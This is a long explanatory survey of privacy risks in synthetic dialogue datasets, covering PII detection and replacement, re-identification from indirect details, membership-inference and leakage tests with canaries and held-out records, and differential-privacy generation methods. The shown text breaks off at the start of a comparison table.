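Privacy checks look for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and telephone numbers. There are three main ways to find it.

The simplest way to detect personal information is to match patterns, often written as regular expressions. An email address, for example, is a string of permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Additional rules can discard strings that fit the pattern but cannot be valid. Pattern matching is fast and works well for details with a fixed format, but it cannot recognise most names. It also fails when the format changes. In a spoken version of one DialogPII dialogue, speech-recognition software transcribed the digits of a passport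 number as words and put a comma in a French postcode. A pattern written for digits would miss the passport number.

Named entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled examples. The model typically marks each token as beginning a detail, continuing one, or falling outside any detail. In "My name is Ana Ruiz", "Ana" begins a person's name and "Ruiz" continues it. Because the model uses the surrounding words, it can learn to label "Paris" as a city in one sentence and a woman's name in another.

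A general-purpose language model can follow broader instructions, such as removing everything that hints at where a speaker works. Kim and colleagues tested this by having models edit invented records. For each detail a model was supposed to hide, they checked whether the exact words remained, whether another model could guess the detail from the edited text, and whether that guess was at least as close as one based on the original.

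GPT-5 hid 90.2% of the details it was told to hide in the easier of two sets of records, but it left at least one exposed in 26% of those records. This is about what one would expect when an instruction covers roughly three details, since the chance of hiding all three would be 0.902³, or about 73%. GPT-5 hid every detail it was told to hide and kept everything it was supposed to keep in 70% of the easier records and 13% of the harder ones. The easier set contained only records that the researchers' own software had edited perfectly, so 70% may be too optimistic for ordinary data. About two-thirds of GPT-5's failures were details left in the text word for word, which a simple text search afterward could have caught.

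A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, with 4 billion parameters, scored 72.5% on the easier set, slightly better than GPT-5. Small models are useful for dataset makers with sensitive seed data, who can run them on their own computers instead of sending the data to an outside company.

### Why a detector cannot tell real from fictional

All three methods recognise a personal detail by its form and the words around it. If a receptionist in a dialogue reads out a telephone number, the text looks the same whether the number is invented or belongs to someone, because that depends on which numbers the telephone network has assigned. A better detector would find more numbers but still couldn't tell which were real.

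The English part of DialogPII, a dataset of generated dialogues for training detectors of personal information, has 147 dialogues and about 10,000 labelled details, or 68 per dialogue. Nearly all of these details are invented, so a detector trained on them is supposed to flag fictional details. Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag every speaker's name in an invented dataset, and the total would not measure how many real people the dataset exposed.

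Telling memorised personal details from those produced by chance requires outside information. *On the Privacy of LLMs* counts only the Enron addresses found in GPT-J's training data. It notes that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. Most dataset makers cannot check training data this way, because the companies behind leading generators do not publish it. A directory can show that a phone number is in use, but not whether the generator memorised it or produced it by chance. Statistical leakage tests try to answer that question.

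### Replacing details with invented ones

A dataset maker can replace every telephone number, email address and street address with a value that cannot belong to anyone, without checking which are real. Replacing a fictional detail with another does not harm the dialogue, so false positives matter much less than they do when a filter discards whole dialogues.

The main alternative to replacing a personal detail with an invented value is replacing it with a label such as "[PHONE]". Labels are safe and show what the software removed, but they make a conversation less natural, and a model trained on it may learn to write them. Invented values keep the dialogue readable, but they can hide a real detail that the software missed, because a reader cannot easily pick out one real name among many invented ones.

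Some invented personal details are safer than others. In their work on suppressing memorised details, Ha and colleagues combined common house numbers and street names with real cities, then used postal software to confirm that each address did not exist. They invented email addresses with invalid domains. For birthdays, they chose any valid date other than the real one, since many people share a birthday and a match means little. North American dialogues can use telephone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199, a range set aside for fiction.

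In one sample dialogue from DialogPII, which was made without such precautions, an invented theft victim gives the police an address on the Rue de la Paix, a real street in Paris. The address makes the dialogue more realistic, but the dataset's makers have no control over who lives or works there.

Replacement also has to be consistent. If software changes "Ana Ruiz" to "Maria Costa" in one turn, it has to change "Ana" and "Mrs Ruiz" in the other turns, along with any email address that contains her name. Lu and colleagues replaced the names in their insurance calls with others of the same gender, which avoids the mismatched pronouns found in SODA. A model that extracted information from the calls had an average F1 of 78.2% before the change and 78.5% after it, so the replacement did not make the data less useful for that task.

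### DialogPII and real telephone calls

Replacement can only change the personal details that a detector finds, and much of the earlier work on detectors used medical documents. Conversations differ from these documents because speakers interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and mention personal details in passing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the English dialogues in DialogPII, which include emergency calls, police reports, therapy sessions and insurance calls. After people corrected the dialogues, two annotators labelled 19 types of personal detail, among them names, streets, ages, professions and family relationships. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87), and a third person helped settle the differences. Gemini then translated the dialogues into ten other languages and set them in suitable cities. Converting every dialogue to synthetic speech and transcribing it introduced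 the kinds of error that occur in real transcripts.

They trained a detector on the written dialogues and tested it on others from the dataset, then on ten real telephone calls between friends and relatives, five in English and five in German. The F1 scores depend on how strict the test is:

| What counts as correct | DialogPII dialogues, 11 languages | Real calls, English and German |
|---|---|---|
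| The whole detail, with the right type | 86.8% | 71.7% |
| Any part of the detail, with the right type | 89.3% | 73.9% |
| The whole detail, with any type | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Any part of the detail, with any type | 91.3% | 85.4% |

For removing personal details, the lower half of the table is more relevant, because a detector that mistakes a postcode for an account number has still found it. By that standard, the detector did fairly well on the real calls. But the first column includes harder languages such as Arabic. For English and German alone, the bottom-row score on DialogPII is about 94.6%, so the drop on real calls is about 9 points, not 6.

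Scores that count partial matches can hide a privacy failure. If the detector finds "Ana" but misses "Ruiz", it gets credit for the name even though the surname is still in the text. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, although a missed detail is usually worse for privacy than an unnecessary replacement. A dataset maker would need the recall for whole details, preferably measured on dialogues like their own.

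Ten calls are a small test, and chats between friends differ from the police reports and medical interviews in DialogPII. The detector might do better on real calls of those kinds. However, reviewers of the translated dialogues found that the same names, hospitals and districts kept recurring. This repetition could make the dataset's own test easier, because the detector may have seen some of the answers in training.

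### What remains after the names are gone

Even a perfect detector of names and numbers can leave enough information to identify someone. Suppose a generated therapy dialogue closely follows a real one. The makers have removed the name, but the client is still a married 43-year-old hospital doctor with a child at home, in a town of 100,000 people. Using made-up shares and treating the details as independent, the number of residents who fit falls quickly:

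| Detail | Share of people who fit | Residents left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | | 100,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
| Is 43 years old | 1 in 80 | 625 |
| Is a hospital doctor | 1 in 100 | about 6 |
| Is married with a child at home | 1 in 2 | about 3 |

A colleague who knows one more fact about her, such as when she last took sick leave, may be able to tell which of the three she is. That colleague would then learn whatever she told her therapist.

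Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much of a person's profile a conversation with a chatbot reveals. They took 240 profiles from a US government health survey, each with up to 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of depression. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in each profile and was instructed to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and offered up to three guesses for every attribute for which it found evidence.

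GPT-5.4 guessed an average of nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. A single conversation therefore revealed 33% of the profile counting only first guesses, or 41% counting all three. GPT-5.4 correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 108. People with severe distress revealed no more than people with mild distress.

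Some of these results look worse than they are. The survey sorts distress into only three levels, so three different guesses must include the right one. A model can also get some attributes right by guessing the most common answer, such as "straight" for sexual orientation. Correctly inferring that someone is depressed does not reveal who they are. The study did not test whether anyone could be named, and GPT-5.4 found evidence of the region where the person lived in only one conversation. Without a location, the table above would have to start with the population of a whole country.

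The comparison with real conversations is less reassuring. Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. The total number of attributes revealed was almost identical, at 9.1 per conversation compared with 9.0, but the kinds of attribute were different:

| Attribute | Generated conversations that reveal it | Real conversations that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
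| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Region | 0.4% | 12% |

The generated clients talked more about their symptoms, while the real ones revealed more ordinary facts that help identify a person. Dialogues that closely follow real conversations could therefore be easier to trace to a person than the generated ones in this study. But the real clients' profiles are not available to check the model's guesses, so the HOPE figures show only where the model found evidence.

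The study's own synthetic data also appears to contain real personal details. The most revealing conversation was that of a 43-year-old married woman with a master's degree who worked in a hospital, had a child at home and had been diagnosed with anxiety and depression. The model wrote her words, but her attributes came from the survey, so they presumably describe a real respondent. Calling the conversation synthetic does not protect her, although the lack of a name or address makes the profile hard for a stranger to trace.

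A revealing combination of details about a wholly invented speaker can match a real person only by chance. It becomes a leak when the details came from seed data, an editor or the generator's memory. PII detectors protect only partly against such leaks. DialogPII labels professions, ages and family relationships, but reports only partial coverage of indirect identifiers because annotators find them hard to label consistently. Its label for any other identifying characteristic appears just 28 times among the 10,000 English details.

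Dataset makers can make personal details less precise instead of deleting them, since little of a therapy session would remain without jobs, ages and relatives. Some of the Privasis edits do this, for example by changing "March 3rd" to "early March", and privacy-aware rewriting can do it automatically. If the 43-year-old hospital doctor becomes a woman in her forties who works in healthcare, and one resident in ten works in healthcare, the number of residents who match the description rises from about three to about 300. The story still makes sense, but the dialogue becomes less useful for studying doctors' working lives.

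## Testing whether generated text reveals its source data

Detecting a telephone number in a generated dialogue does not show whether it came from the source data. A leakage test looks for evidence that source information has leaked by comparing how well the generated text fits records the generator used and similar records it did not use. If the text fits the used records noticeably better, some information has passed from the source into the dataset.

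Suppose a counselling service fine-tunes a model on its clients' conversations and publishes dialogues that the model generates. An employer suspects that one of the staff is a client and has a good idea of what she would have said. Membership inference means trying to work out whether her conversation was in the source data. If the employer correctly inferred that it was, they would learn that she had counselling, even if no generated dialogue contained her name. Dataset makers can try this attack on their own data before release to see how well it works.

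### Membership inference from text alone

Many membership attacks require access to the model to check how probable it finds a given text. *The Canary's Echo* studied attackers who have only the generated text. The study fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on either 43,296 excerpts from film reviews or 120,000 news articles, then generated the same number of new texts. Before training, 1,000 canaries (artificial records planted to test for leaks) were written, and about half were added to the source data, with 12 copies of each. The attack had to identify from the generated text which canaries had been in the training data.

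The most successful method counts pairs of neighbouring words. It estimates how likely one word is to follow another as

P(second word | first word) = (occurrences of the pair + 1) ÷ (occurrences of the first word + V)

where V is the number of different words in the vocabulary. Adding 1 prevents a pair that never occurs from having a probability of zero. Suppose V is 8,000 and "sister" occurs 2,000 times in the generated dialogues. If "sister Ottilie" occurs four times, its probability is 5 in 10,000, and if it never occurs, 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities of all the pairs in a canary gives the probability of the whole text.

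Some sentences are probable regardless of what the model was trained on. The researchers therefore fine-tuned four comparison models, each with a different selection of canaries, and divided each canary's probability by its average probability in text from those models. They also tried a simpler method, averaging the similarity scores of the 25 generated texts most similar to a canary.

AUC here is the chance that a canary from the source scores higher than one that the researchers left out, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper's headline results are 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news, but the exact figure depends on the method and the type of canary:

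| Source and canary | Attack on the model | Word pairs | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ordinary text | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Reviews, unusual text | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| News, ordinary text | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| News, unusual text | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

Word pairs worked better than similarity because the leaked information was spread across many texts, with little in each. In a later test with 50-word canaries, about 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the generated reviews if the model had seen the canary, compared with 28.0 if it had not. Eight-word sequences from the canaries almost never appeared in either case, so a search for copied phrases would have found almost nothing despite the leak.

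With an AUC of about 0.7, an attacker could identify a few people's source records with some confidence, but not most of them. In the most successful test on reviews, with 16 copies of each canary, an attacker who wrongly flagged 1% of the unused canaries as used would have correctly flagged 6.9% of the used ones. If half the canaries were used, 87% of those flagged would be correct.

Attacks on the model worked much better. The attack on the text needed 16 copies of each canary to do about as well as the attack on the model did with two. Publishing the dialogues but keeping the model private therefore reduces the risk. A real conversation also usually appears only once in the source, although a client may tell the same unusual story in every session. The attacker in these experiments had the exact text of each canary, whereas the employer in the example would have to guess what the client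 had said.

An average over many records can hide a serious risk to a few unusual people. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for generators with formal privacy protection, therefore tests its attack on outliers, the records least like the others. The attacker sees only the released text and uses word sequences to score each record.

### What makes a good canary

The best canaries for attacking a model are usually strange. A model cannot predict a random string of words from general knowledge, so if it gives that string a high probability, it has probably memorised it. The same string is a poor canary for generated text, because a model that writes film reviews, for example, is unlikely to produce it. *The Canary's Echo* found that as canaries became stranger, the attack on the model improved, while the attack on the text eventually did no better than guessing. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025),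 a guide to generating private synthetic data, also explains this way why standard canaries work less well when only the text is public.

A canary with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending avoids this problem. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text so far. Because the canary's opening is ordinary, the generator often begins texts in a similar way. If it has memorised the canary, it is then more likely to continue with parts of the unusual ending. In a dataset of insurance calls, for example, a canary could begin with a customer reporting damage to a parked car and end with a runaway wheel of cheese breaking the car's mirror.

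The researchers tested openings of different lengths while keeping the overall strangeness of the canaries constant:

| Ordinary opening | AUC, reviews | AUC, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 words | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 words | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 words | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Whole canary | 0.741 | 0.676 |

A mixed canary gave the best result on both datasets, but on news, a 10-word opening did worse than no opening. With about 500 canaries on each side, chance could also explain the gap between 0.760 and 0.741 on reviews. The evidence that an ordinary opening helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that a canary also needs an unusual ending.

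### Training a second model on the released text

Counting word pairs misses subtler traces, such as a slight rise in how often the generated text mentions a canary's subject. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for these by training another language model on the released text. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on the Enron emails along with ten copies of each of 3,000 canaries, and had it write 100,000 new emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma, the attack model, on the new emails and scored each canary as

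s = log P(canary | attack model) − log P(canary | original model)

The second term corrects for canaries to which Gemma would assign a high probability anyway. Canaries in the source data should score higher than 3,000 similar ones that the researchers left out. This attack was much stronger than word-pair counting for every type of canary the researchers tried. It resembles subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that does not visibly contain it.

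Mitchell and colleagues also tried to recover the text of the canaries. They gave the attack model the first 50 tokens of a canary and had it predict the next ten. Its predictions were exact or nearly exact significantly more often for used canaries than for unused ones. Someone who knew the start of a confidential email might therefore be able to learn what came next using only the generated emails, although this evidence comes from emails that were repeated ten times in the source data.

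The best canary depends on the attack. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write their canaries and varied its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less common. Very strange canaries worked best for membership inference, though completely random tokens worked worst. Fairly natural canaries worked best for recovering text. Canaries with an ordinary opening did better than these only when the researchers returned to counting word pairs.

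Even with the stronger attack, the text revealed much less than direct access to the fine-tuned model did. The researchers did not vary the number of generated emails, so they could not say whether a larger release would reveal more.

The paper's pseudocode could mislead anyone who repeats the procedure, because it appears to add the used canaries to the attack model's training data, which would reveal which canaries were used. The main text describes training on the generated emails alone, and the large gap between the two attacks suggests that the researchers followed that method.

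The canaries in this test also replaced 6.4% of the source emails, and some types made the generated emails less like real ones. A dataset maker can avoid both problems by training a separate model for the test, but that roughly doubles the amount of training, and the result then applies to a slightly different model.

### Comparing used and held-out records

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, describe a test that needs no canaries and no access to the generator. It compares the generated text with real records, some of which the generator never received. For the counselling service, it would work like this:

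1. Assign each client at random to a used half or a held-out half.
2. Generate dialogues from the used half only.
3. List the rare features in both halves, such as a telephone number that only one client mentions.
4. Search the generated dialogues for those features.
5. Count the matches with used clients and with held-out clients separately.

The researchers looked for three kinds of rare feature. The first was personal details that Google's detection software found in only one record. The second was any sequence of 11 to 20 words that occurred in only one record. For the third, they used an embedding model to find the 5% of records least similar in meaning to the others, then measured how close the nearest generated text came to each.

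A match with a held-out client is a phantom disclosure, because the generator did not receive that client's conversations. Amin and colleagues suggest three causes. The generator may have learned a general pattern, such as the local area code, which makes it more likely to produce a real number. It may already have learned the format of such details, for example that American telephone numbers have ten digits. Or its original training data may have included the held-out record, if the record was public.

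The held-out half of the clients works like the control group in a medical trial. Its matches with the generated text show how many matches to expect without any leak. If the half used for generation has more matches, that is evidence that the generated text reveals something about its source data.

The random split has to be by client rather than by conversation. If one client's sessions fell into both halves, the generator could learn her phone number from the used half, and the test would also find it in the held-out half. Relatives who mention the same address could cause a similar problem.

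### The zero-learning test

A few extra matches with the used half could be luck. The zero-learning test starts from the assumption that the generator learned nothing from the source. If so, each matching record is as likely to be in one half as in the other, and about half of all matches should come from used records. The test calculates a lower bound on the share of matches that come from the used half:

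lower bound = (T − √(½ × ln(1/α) × (d₁² + d₂² + …))) ÷ M

M is the total number of matches, T is the number from the used half, and each d is the number of matches in one record. The researchers set α, the accepted risk of a false alarm, at 5%. A lower bound above 0.5 is evidence of a leak.

One of the researchers' datasets, Postings, consists of job advertisements from LinkedIn. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each used advertisement and told it to leave out personal details and avoid copying sentences. The rewritten text still contained 121 rare personal details from the original advertisements, 116 of them from the used half and five from the held-out half. If each matching record contains one match, the squares add up to 121 and the calculation is

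√(½ × 3.00 × 121) ≈ 13.5

(116 − 13.5) ÷ 121 ≈ 0.85

The paper reports 0.836, which is slightly lower, evidently because some records contained more than one match. Both figures are far above 0.5, so the rewriting clearly leaked personal details. The five phantoms suggest that about five of the 116 used matches were also coincidences, which leaves about 111 leaks, so the bound does not mean that 84% of the matches were leaks. Many of these details may have been recruiters' business contacts, but the instruction to remove personal information still failed.

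The squares in the formula stop a single copied passage from counting as many separate leaks. A copied passage of 50 words contains 355 overlapping sequences of 11 to 20 words, all from the same record. When the researchers tested rewritten comments from the *New York Times* website, 1,358 of the 1,368 matching sequences came from the used half. The lower bound was still only 0.308, probably because a few comments supplied most of the matches. The researchers could not rule out chance with this test, although a different test on the same comments found a strong leak.

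### Paraphrases and fine-tuned models

Amin and colleagues found that strong leak by scoring each of the most unusual 5% of comments on how similar its meaning was to that of the closest rewritten comment. Comments used to produce the rewritten set scored higher than held-out ones, with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 on tweets. In one example, a reader complained that Colombian football clubs once owned by drug traffickers had kept their titles. The rewritten comment used different words but named the same clubs and the same family of traffickers, and made the same complaint.

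This result is less surprising given that every used comment had its own rewritten version and no held-out comment did. A good paraphrase is close in meaning to the original. The same is true of any dialogue dataset that rewrites real conversations one by one. A friend who knows the story a client told a therapist could recognise it in the paraphrase, and a search for names or copied phrases would not detect this risk.

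The paper also reports better results than the word-pair method from *The Canary's Echo*, which had an AUC of 0.51 on the rewritten news comments. The two results are not directly comparable, because the word-pair method was used to look for canaries, while the new method was used to look for the most unusual real comments.

Phantoms were much more common when the researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model and had it write 100,000 new records. On Finance, a dataset of fictitious financial documents, the output contained 763 rare personal details from the original records, 492 from the used half and 271 from the held-out half.

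The paper counts the 271 held-out matches as phantoms, or 36% of the total, but the real share of coincidences is probably higher. If 271 details from the held-out half appeared by chance, about as many from the used half should have too, which leaves roughly 221 of the 492 used matches as leaks. A team without a held-out half would have reported all 492 as leaks. The leak is still real, with a lower bound of 0.590. The proportion of phantoms could be quite different with real customers' documents, because software wrote these ones and may have used a limited range of names and number formats.

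Two of the paper's other results for fine-tuned models contain an error. For word sequences in the Finance data, 11,942 of 20,491 matches came from the used half, a share of 0.58, but the published lower bound is 0.827. A lower bound cannot be higher than the share it is based on. The word-sequence result for another dataset, Panorama, has the same error. The figures for Postings and for personal details in Finance are consistent with the formula.

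### What a clean result leaves open

A leakage test that finds no leak does not prove that there is none, because a different attack may succeed, as one based on meaning did with the news comments. Mitchell and colleagues therefore describe low measured leakage as necessary but often not sufficient for privacy.

The zero-learning test can also miss a leak that produces few matches. With equal halves and one match per record, it needs at least six matches, all from the used half, before the lower bound passes 0.5. If a generator reveals only two clients' telephone numbers, the test will not detect a leak, even though both clients have lost their privacy. The dataset's makers should therefore read the list of matches as well as the test result.

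Holding out half of the source also leaves less data to generate from. Holding out only 10% would leave more, but the lower bound would then have to exceed 0.9. In the Postings example it would be about 0.85, and only 0.89 even if all 121 matches came from used records. The team would need at least 150 matches to detect any leak.

The test covers only the source that the team supplies, not the generator's original training text. If the counselling service used a model already trained on some clients' public posts, the model might reproduce details from both the used and held-out halves of the source. The test would count the held-out matches as phantoms and treat a similar number of used matches as coincidences, even though the model had memorised all of these details. That is correct if the team only wants to know how much risk the service's own data added, but the test doesn't measure the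 risk from the model's earlier training.

The test does not apply to dialogues generated only from invented scenarios, because these have no source records to divide. Their makers therefore cannot use it to support a claim that fully synthetic data raises no privacy concerns. To run a similar test, they would need the generator's training text and comparable text that the generator had never seen.

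Phantoms can also harm real people, so it makes sense to replace details such as telephone numbers even if the zero-learning test finds nothing. But deleting the matches and running the same search again proves little, because the team has already removed the text that the search detects, and leaks in other wording may remain.

### Near-copy rates

A cheaper check is to measure how many generated records are suspiciously close to real ones. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a generated conversation counts as copy-like if it is at least as close to a real training conversation as that conversation's nearest real neighbour is. The researchers applied the same rule to held-out real conversations, because some real lessons resemble each other without any copying. The table shows results for mathematics tutoring:

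| Conversations | Copy-like | Unusually far from real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Real, held out | 30% | 5% |
| The paper's method, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 12% |
| Prompts alone, GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 23% |
| Prompts alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 74% |

A low rate can simply mean the conversations are unrealistic. In the set with the 1% rate (last row), about three-quarters of the conversations were unusually far from any real lesson.

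The measure also ignores most of the wording, because it compares features such as message length, how often the tutor gives hints and whether the pupil's confusion ends. A generated lesson that repeated a real pupil's name and school would pass if its features were different enough. The measure could also count a lesson as copy-like when its wording is new but its pattern of hints and questions is familiar.

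Without held-out records, near-copy rates are even harder to interpret. Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (*When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, 2025) group generated table rows, such as artificial patient records, into clusters and take the most central row of each. They measure leakage as the share of these rows that lie within a chosen distance of any real record. But many patients are alike, so a generator that learned only the typical ages and diagnoses at a hospital would also produce rows close to real ones. To separate leakage from ordinary resemblance, Mustaquim and colleagues would also need to measure the distance to records of similar patients outside the training data.

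### Evidence from dialogues

Almost none of this evidence comes from dialogues. The experiments used film reviews, news, emails, online comments, job advertisements and financial documents. Amin and colleagues print an example from the Finance data that is a customer-support chat in Dutch. In the closest generated text, a customer has the same problem creating an account, and the wording is nearly the same. Many customers could have that problem, so the match alone does not show that the generator copied a particular chat.

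Dialogues could leak more than short reviews because they are longer and speakers may return to the same personal details over several turns. But dialogues also contain many greetings and stock phrases that identify nobody, which could reduce leakage. None of the published experiments described here shows which effect is larger.

One counselling project has run a membership test. For *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected about 11,000 descriptions of people's problems from two public Chinese counselling websites. A language model cleaned these and expanded them into short profiles. Other models then played client and counsellor to produce MindCorpus, a dataset of about 5,700 sessions. The researchers used MindCorpus to train a counselling model called MindChat.

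The paper tests the privacy of the model, MindChat, not the dataset, MindCorpus. The researchers trained a version of MindChat on 200 generated sessions and tried to distinguish these from 200 others by how well the model predicted each one. The AUC was 0.737 with ordinary training and 0.725 with the strictest setting of differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one part of its data. The paper concludes that differential privacy reduced leakage under all three attacks it tried, but in one of them the AUC was slightly higher with the strictest setting than without protection (0.695 compared with 0.692).

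Even a perfect result on this test would not mean that the people who wrote the original posts were protected. The test measures whether an attacker can tell that a generated session was used to train MindChat, but the people at risk are those whose posts were turned into sessions. A reader who searched the two websites for an unusual combination of problems from MindCorpus might find the original post. Xue and colleagues did not test how often this would work. They could do so by generating sessions from a random half of the posts and comparing those sessions with both halves, particularly by meaning, since the cleaning step had already changed the wording.

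Wang and colleagues inferred speakers' attributes from generated mental-health conversations, but they did not test whether anyone could tell which survey respondents had supplied the profiles. A membership test could compare those inferred attributes with the 240 profiles the researchers used and with 240 similar profiles from the same survey that they did not use. If the attributes matched exactly one person much more often among the used profiles than among the unused ones, the conversations would reveal who their sources were.

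## Ways of generating dialogues that limit leakage

Dataset makers who start from real conversations can limit leakage during generation as well as test for it afterwards. Differential privacy (DP) limits leakage by mathematically capping how much the output can depend on any one record. Other methods, such as having a language model rewrite the source and change its rare details, come with no guarantee, so evidence that they work has to come from tests.

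### What epsilon promises

Let D be the source data, and let D′ be the same data with one record added or removed. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

For the counselling service, M is the whole process that turns clients' conversations into published dialogues. The probability of publishing any particular set of dialogues must be nearly the same with or without a given client's conversation. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close these two probabilities must be, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, usually less than 1 divided by the number of records.

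This also limits what the employer in the earlier example can learn. Suppose the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the woman's conversation was in the source. Leaving δ aside, the published dialogues can multiply the odds by at most e^ε:

| ε | e^ε | Highest level the employer's estimate could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

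*How to DP-fy Your Data* calls ε values under 1 strong and values below 10 reasonable. An ε of 8 may not look reasonable in this table because the limit describes the worst case, an attacker who already has every other record and plenty of computing power. Real attackers usually learn much less. The limit also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee holds whatever people later do to the dialogues, as long as they don't use the real conversations again. Makers can therefore run filters for harmful content without weakening it. A filter that removes near-copies of real conversations has to compare against them, so it uses part of the privacy budget, the total ε the makers allow. With a budget of 10, for example, they could use 9 for training the generator and 1 for choosing among its outputs.

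### What counts as one record

A differential privacy guarantee covers one record, and the makers decide whether a record is a message, a dialogue or everything a person said. *Urania* (2025), a system for summarising chatbot conversations, protects single conversations and leaves protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) protects stretches of 512 tokens. Because the records differ, the same value of ε would not mean equal privacy in these two projects.

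If the service protects each conversation with an ε of 1, a client with ten sessions has an overall ε of up to 10. If it instead protects each message with the same ε and she wrote 200, her overall ε is up to 200, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Protecting smaller units makes a method look better because splitting the data produces more records, and each one is easier to hide.

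To protect each client rather than each conversation, the dataset's makers can keep one conversation per client, or limit the number per client and add more noise. But conversations have more than one speaker, and a guarantee for each client does little for a counsellor who may appear in hundreds of sessions. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends protecting at least everything from one user where possible, though one person may have two accounts, or two people may share one.

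### Training the generator with noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of the usual way of training a model:

1. Pick a random batch of real conversations.
2. For each conversation, calculate the gradient g, a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's parameters so that it predicts that conversation better.
3. Clip the gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g ÷ max(1, |g| ÷ C).
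4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every number, divide by the batch size and update the model.
5. Work out how much of the privacy budget the step used, and stop before it runs out.

If C is 1, a conversation's gradient of length 4 is divided by 4, while one of length 0.5 is unchanged. No conversation can move the total by more than 1, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Patterns that many conversations share add up, so they can still be detected despite the noise. The simplest way to calculate the total ε is to add up the ε of every step, but specialised software can prove a much lower total. After training, the makers can generate as many dialogues as they like without further loss of privacy.

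DP-SGD needs access to the model's parameters, which rules out many leading commercial models. It is slow because common training software does not readily supply a separate gradient for each example, and it needs large batches to average out the noise. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends it for more than 10,000 private records and advises against it for fewer than 5,000, so a small counselling service could not use it well.

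The noise also makes the generator less accurate. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They included articles on artificial intelligence and science that were too new for its original training data, then had it write articles from their titles. The scores are the share of claims that an automatic checker judged the real article to support:

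| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| DP, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| DP, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, the model with an ε of 8 did no better than one that had not been trained on them. Human readers found a larger gap. On 15 topics where both models had scored at least 50%, they found support for 54% of the claims from ordinary fine-tuning and 32% of those from DP with an ε of 16. The model wrote false claims in place of facts it had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, often favoured the DP model despite these errors. Makers who use DP-SGD therefore need a hallucination check more than others do, and good perplexity cannot replace one.

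Newer models have trouble too. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) built a collection of texts about fictional creatures in which each tested fact appeared in about 200 records. Gemma 3 models were trained on synthetic versions of the texts, then asked questions such as what type of creature a Boreling is. Synthetic text made without DP passed on much of the knowledge. Text made with DP generally did not, even at an ε of 100, which is far too weak to give a useful privacy guarantee. The paper argues that no reasonable privacy setting should erase a fact found in hundreds of records, and so attributes the loss to current methods rather than privacy itself. A dataset maker who only wants the tone and flow of counselling may lose less than one who wants a model to learn the symptoms of a new disease.

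### Adding noise without training

Private prediction adds noise while the model generates text, without changing the model itself. The software puts different real conversations into separate prompts, each with an instruction to write a similar text. For every prompt, the model gives probabilities for the next token. The software combines these with some randomness, chooses one token, adds it to all the prompts and repeats. Each conversation appears in only one prompt, so it has little influence on which token is chosen.

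Every token uses some of the privacy budget, so longer dialogues use more of it. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, 1,000 private records yield about 25 texts of 200 tokens with an ε of 10. If budget use rises in proportion to length, the same records would yield about five dialogues of 1,000 tokens. Some versions save budget by using a public model's prediction whenever it agrees with the private one, since much of any conversation is predictable.

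Private selection, often called private evolution, keeps the real conversations out of the prompts. A public model writes a pool of candidate dialogues from a general description. The software then uses an embedding model to find the candidate closest in meaning to each real conversation and counts each match as a vote. It adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular candidates and has the public model write variations on them for the next round. To protect each client and not just each conversation, it can limit the total vote from one client's conversations.

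| | DP-SGD | Private prediction | Private selection |
|---|---|---|---|
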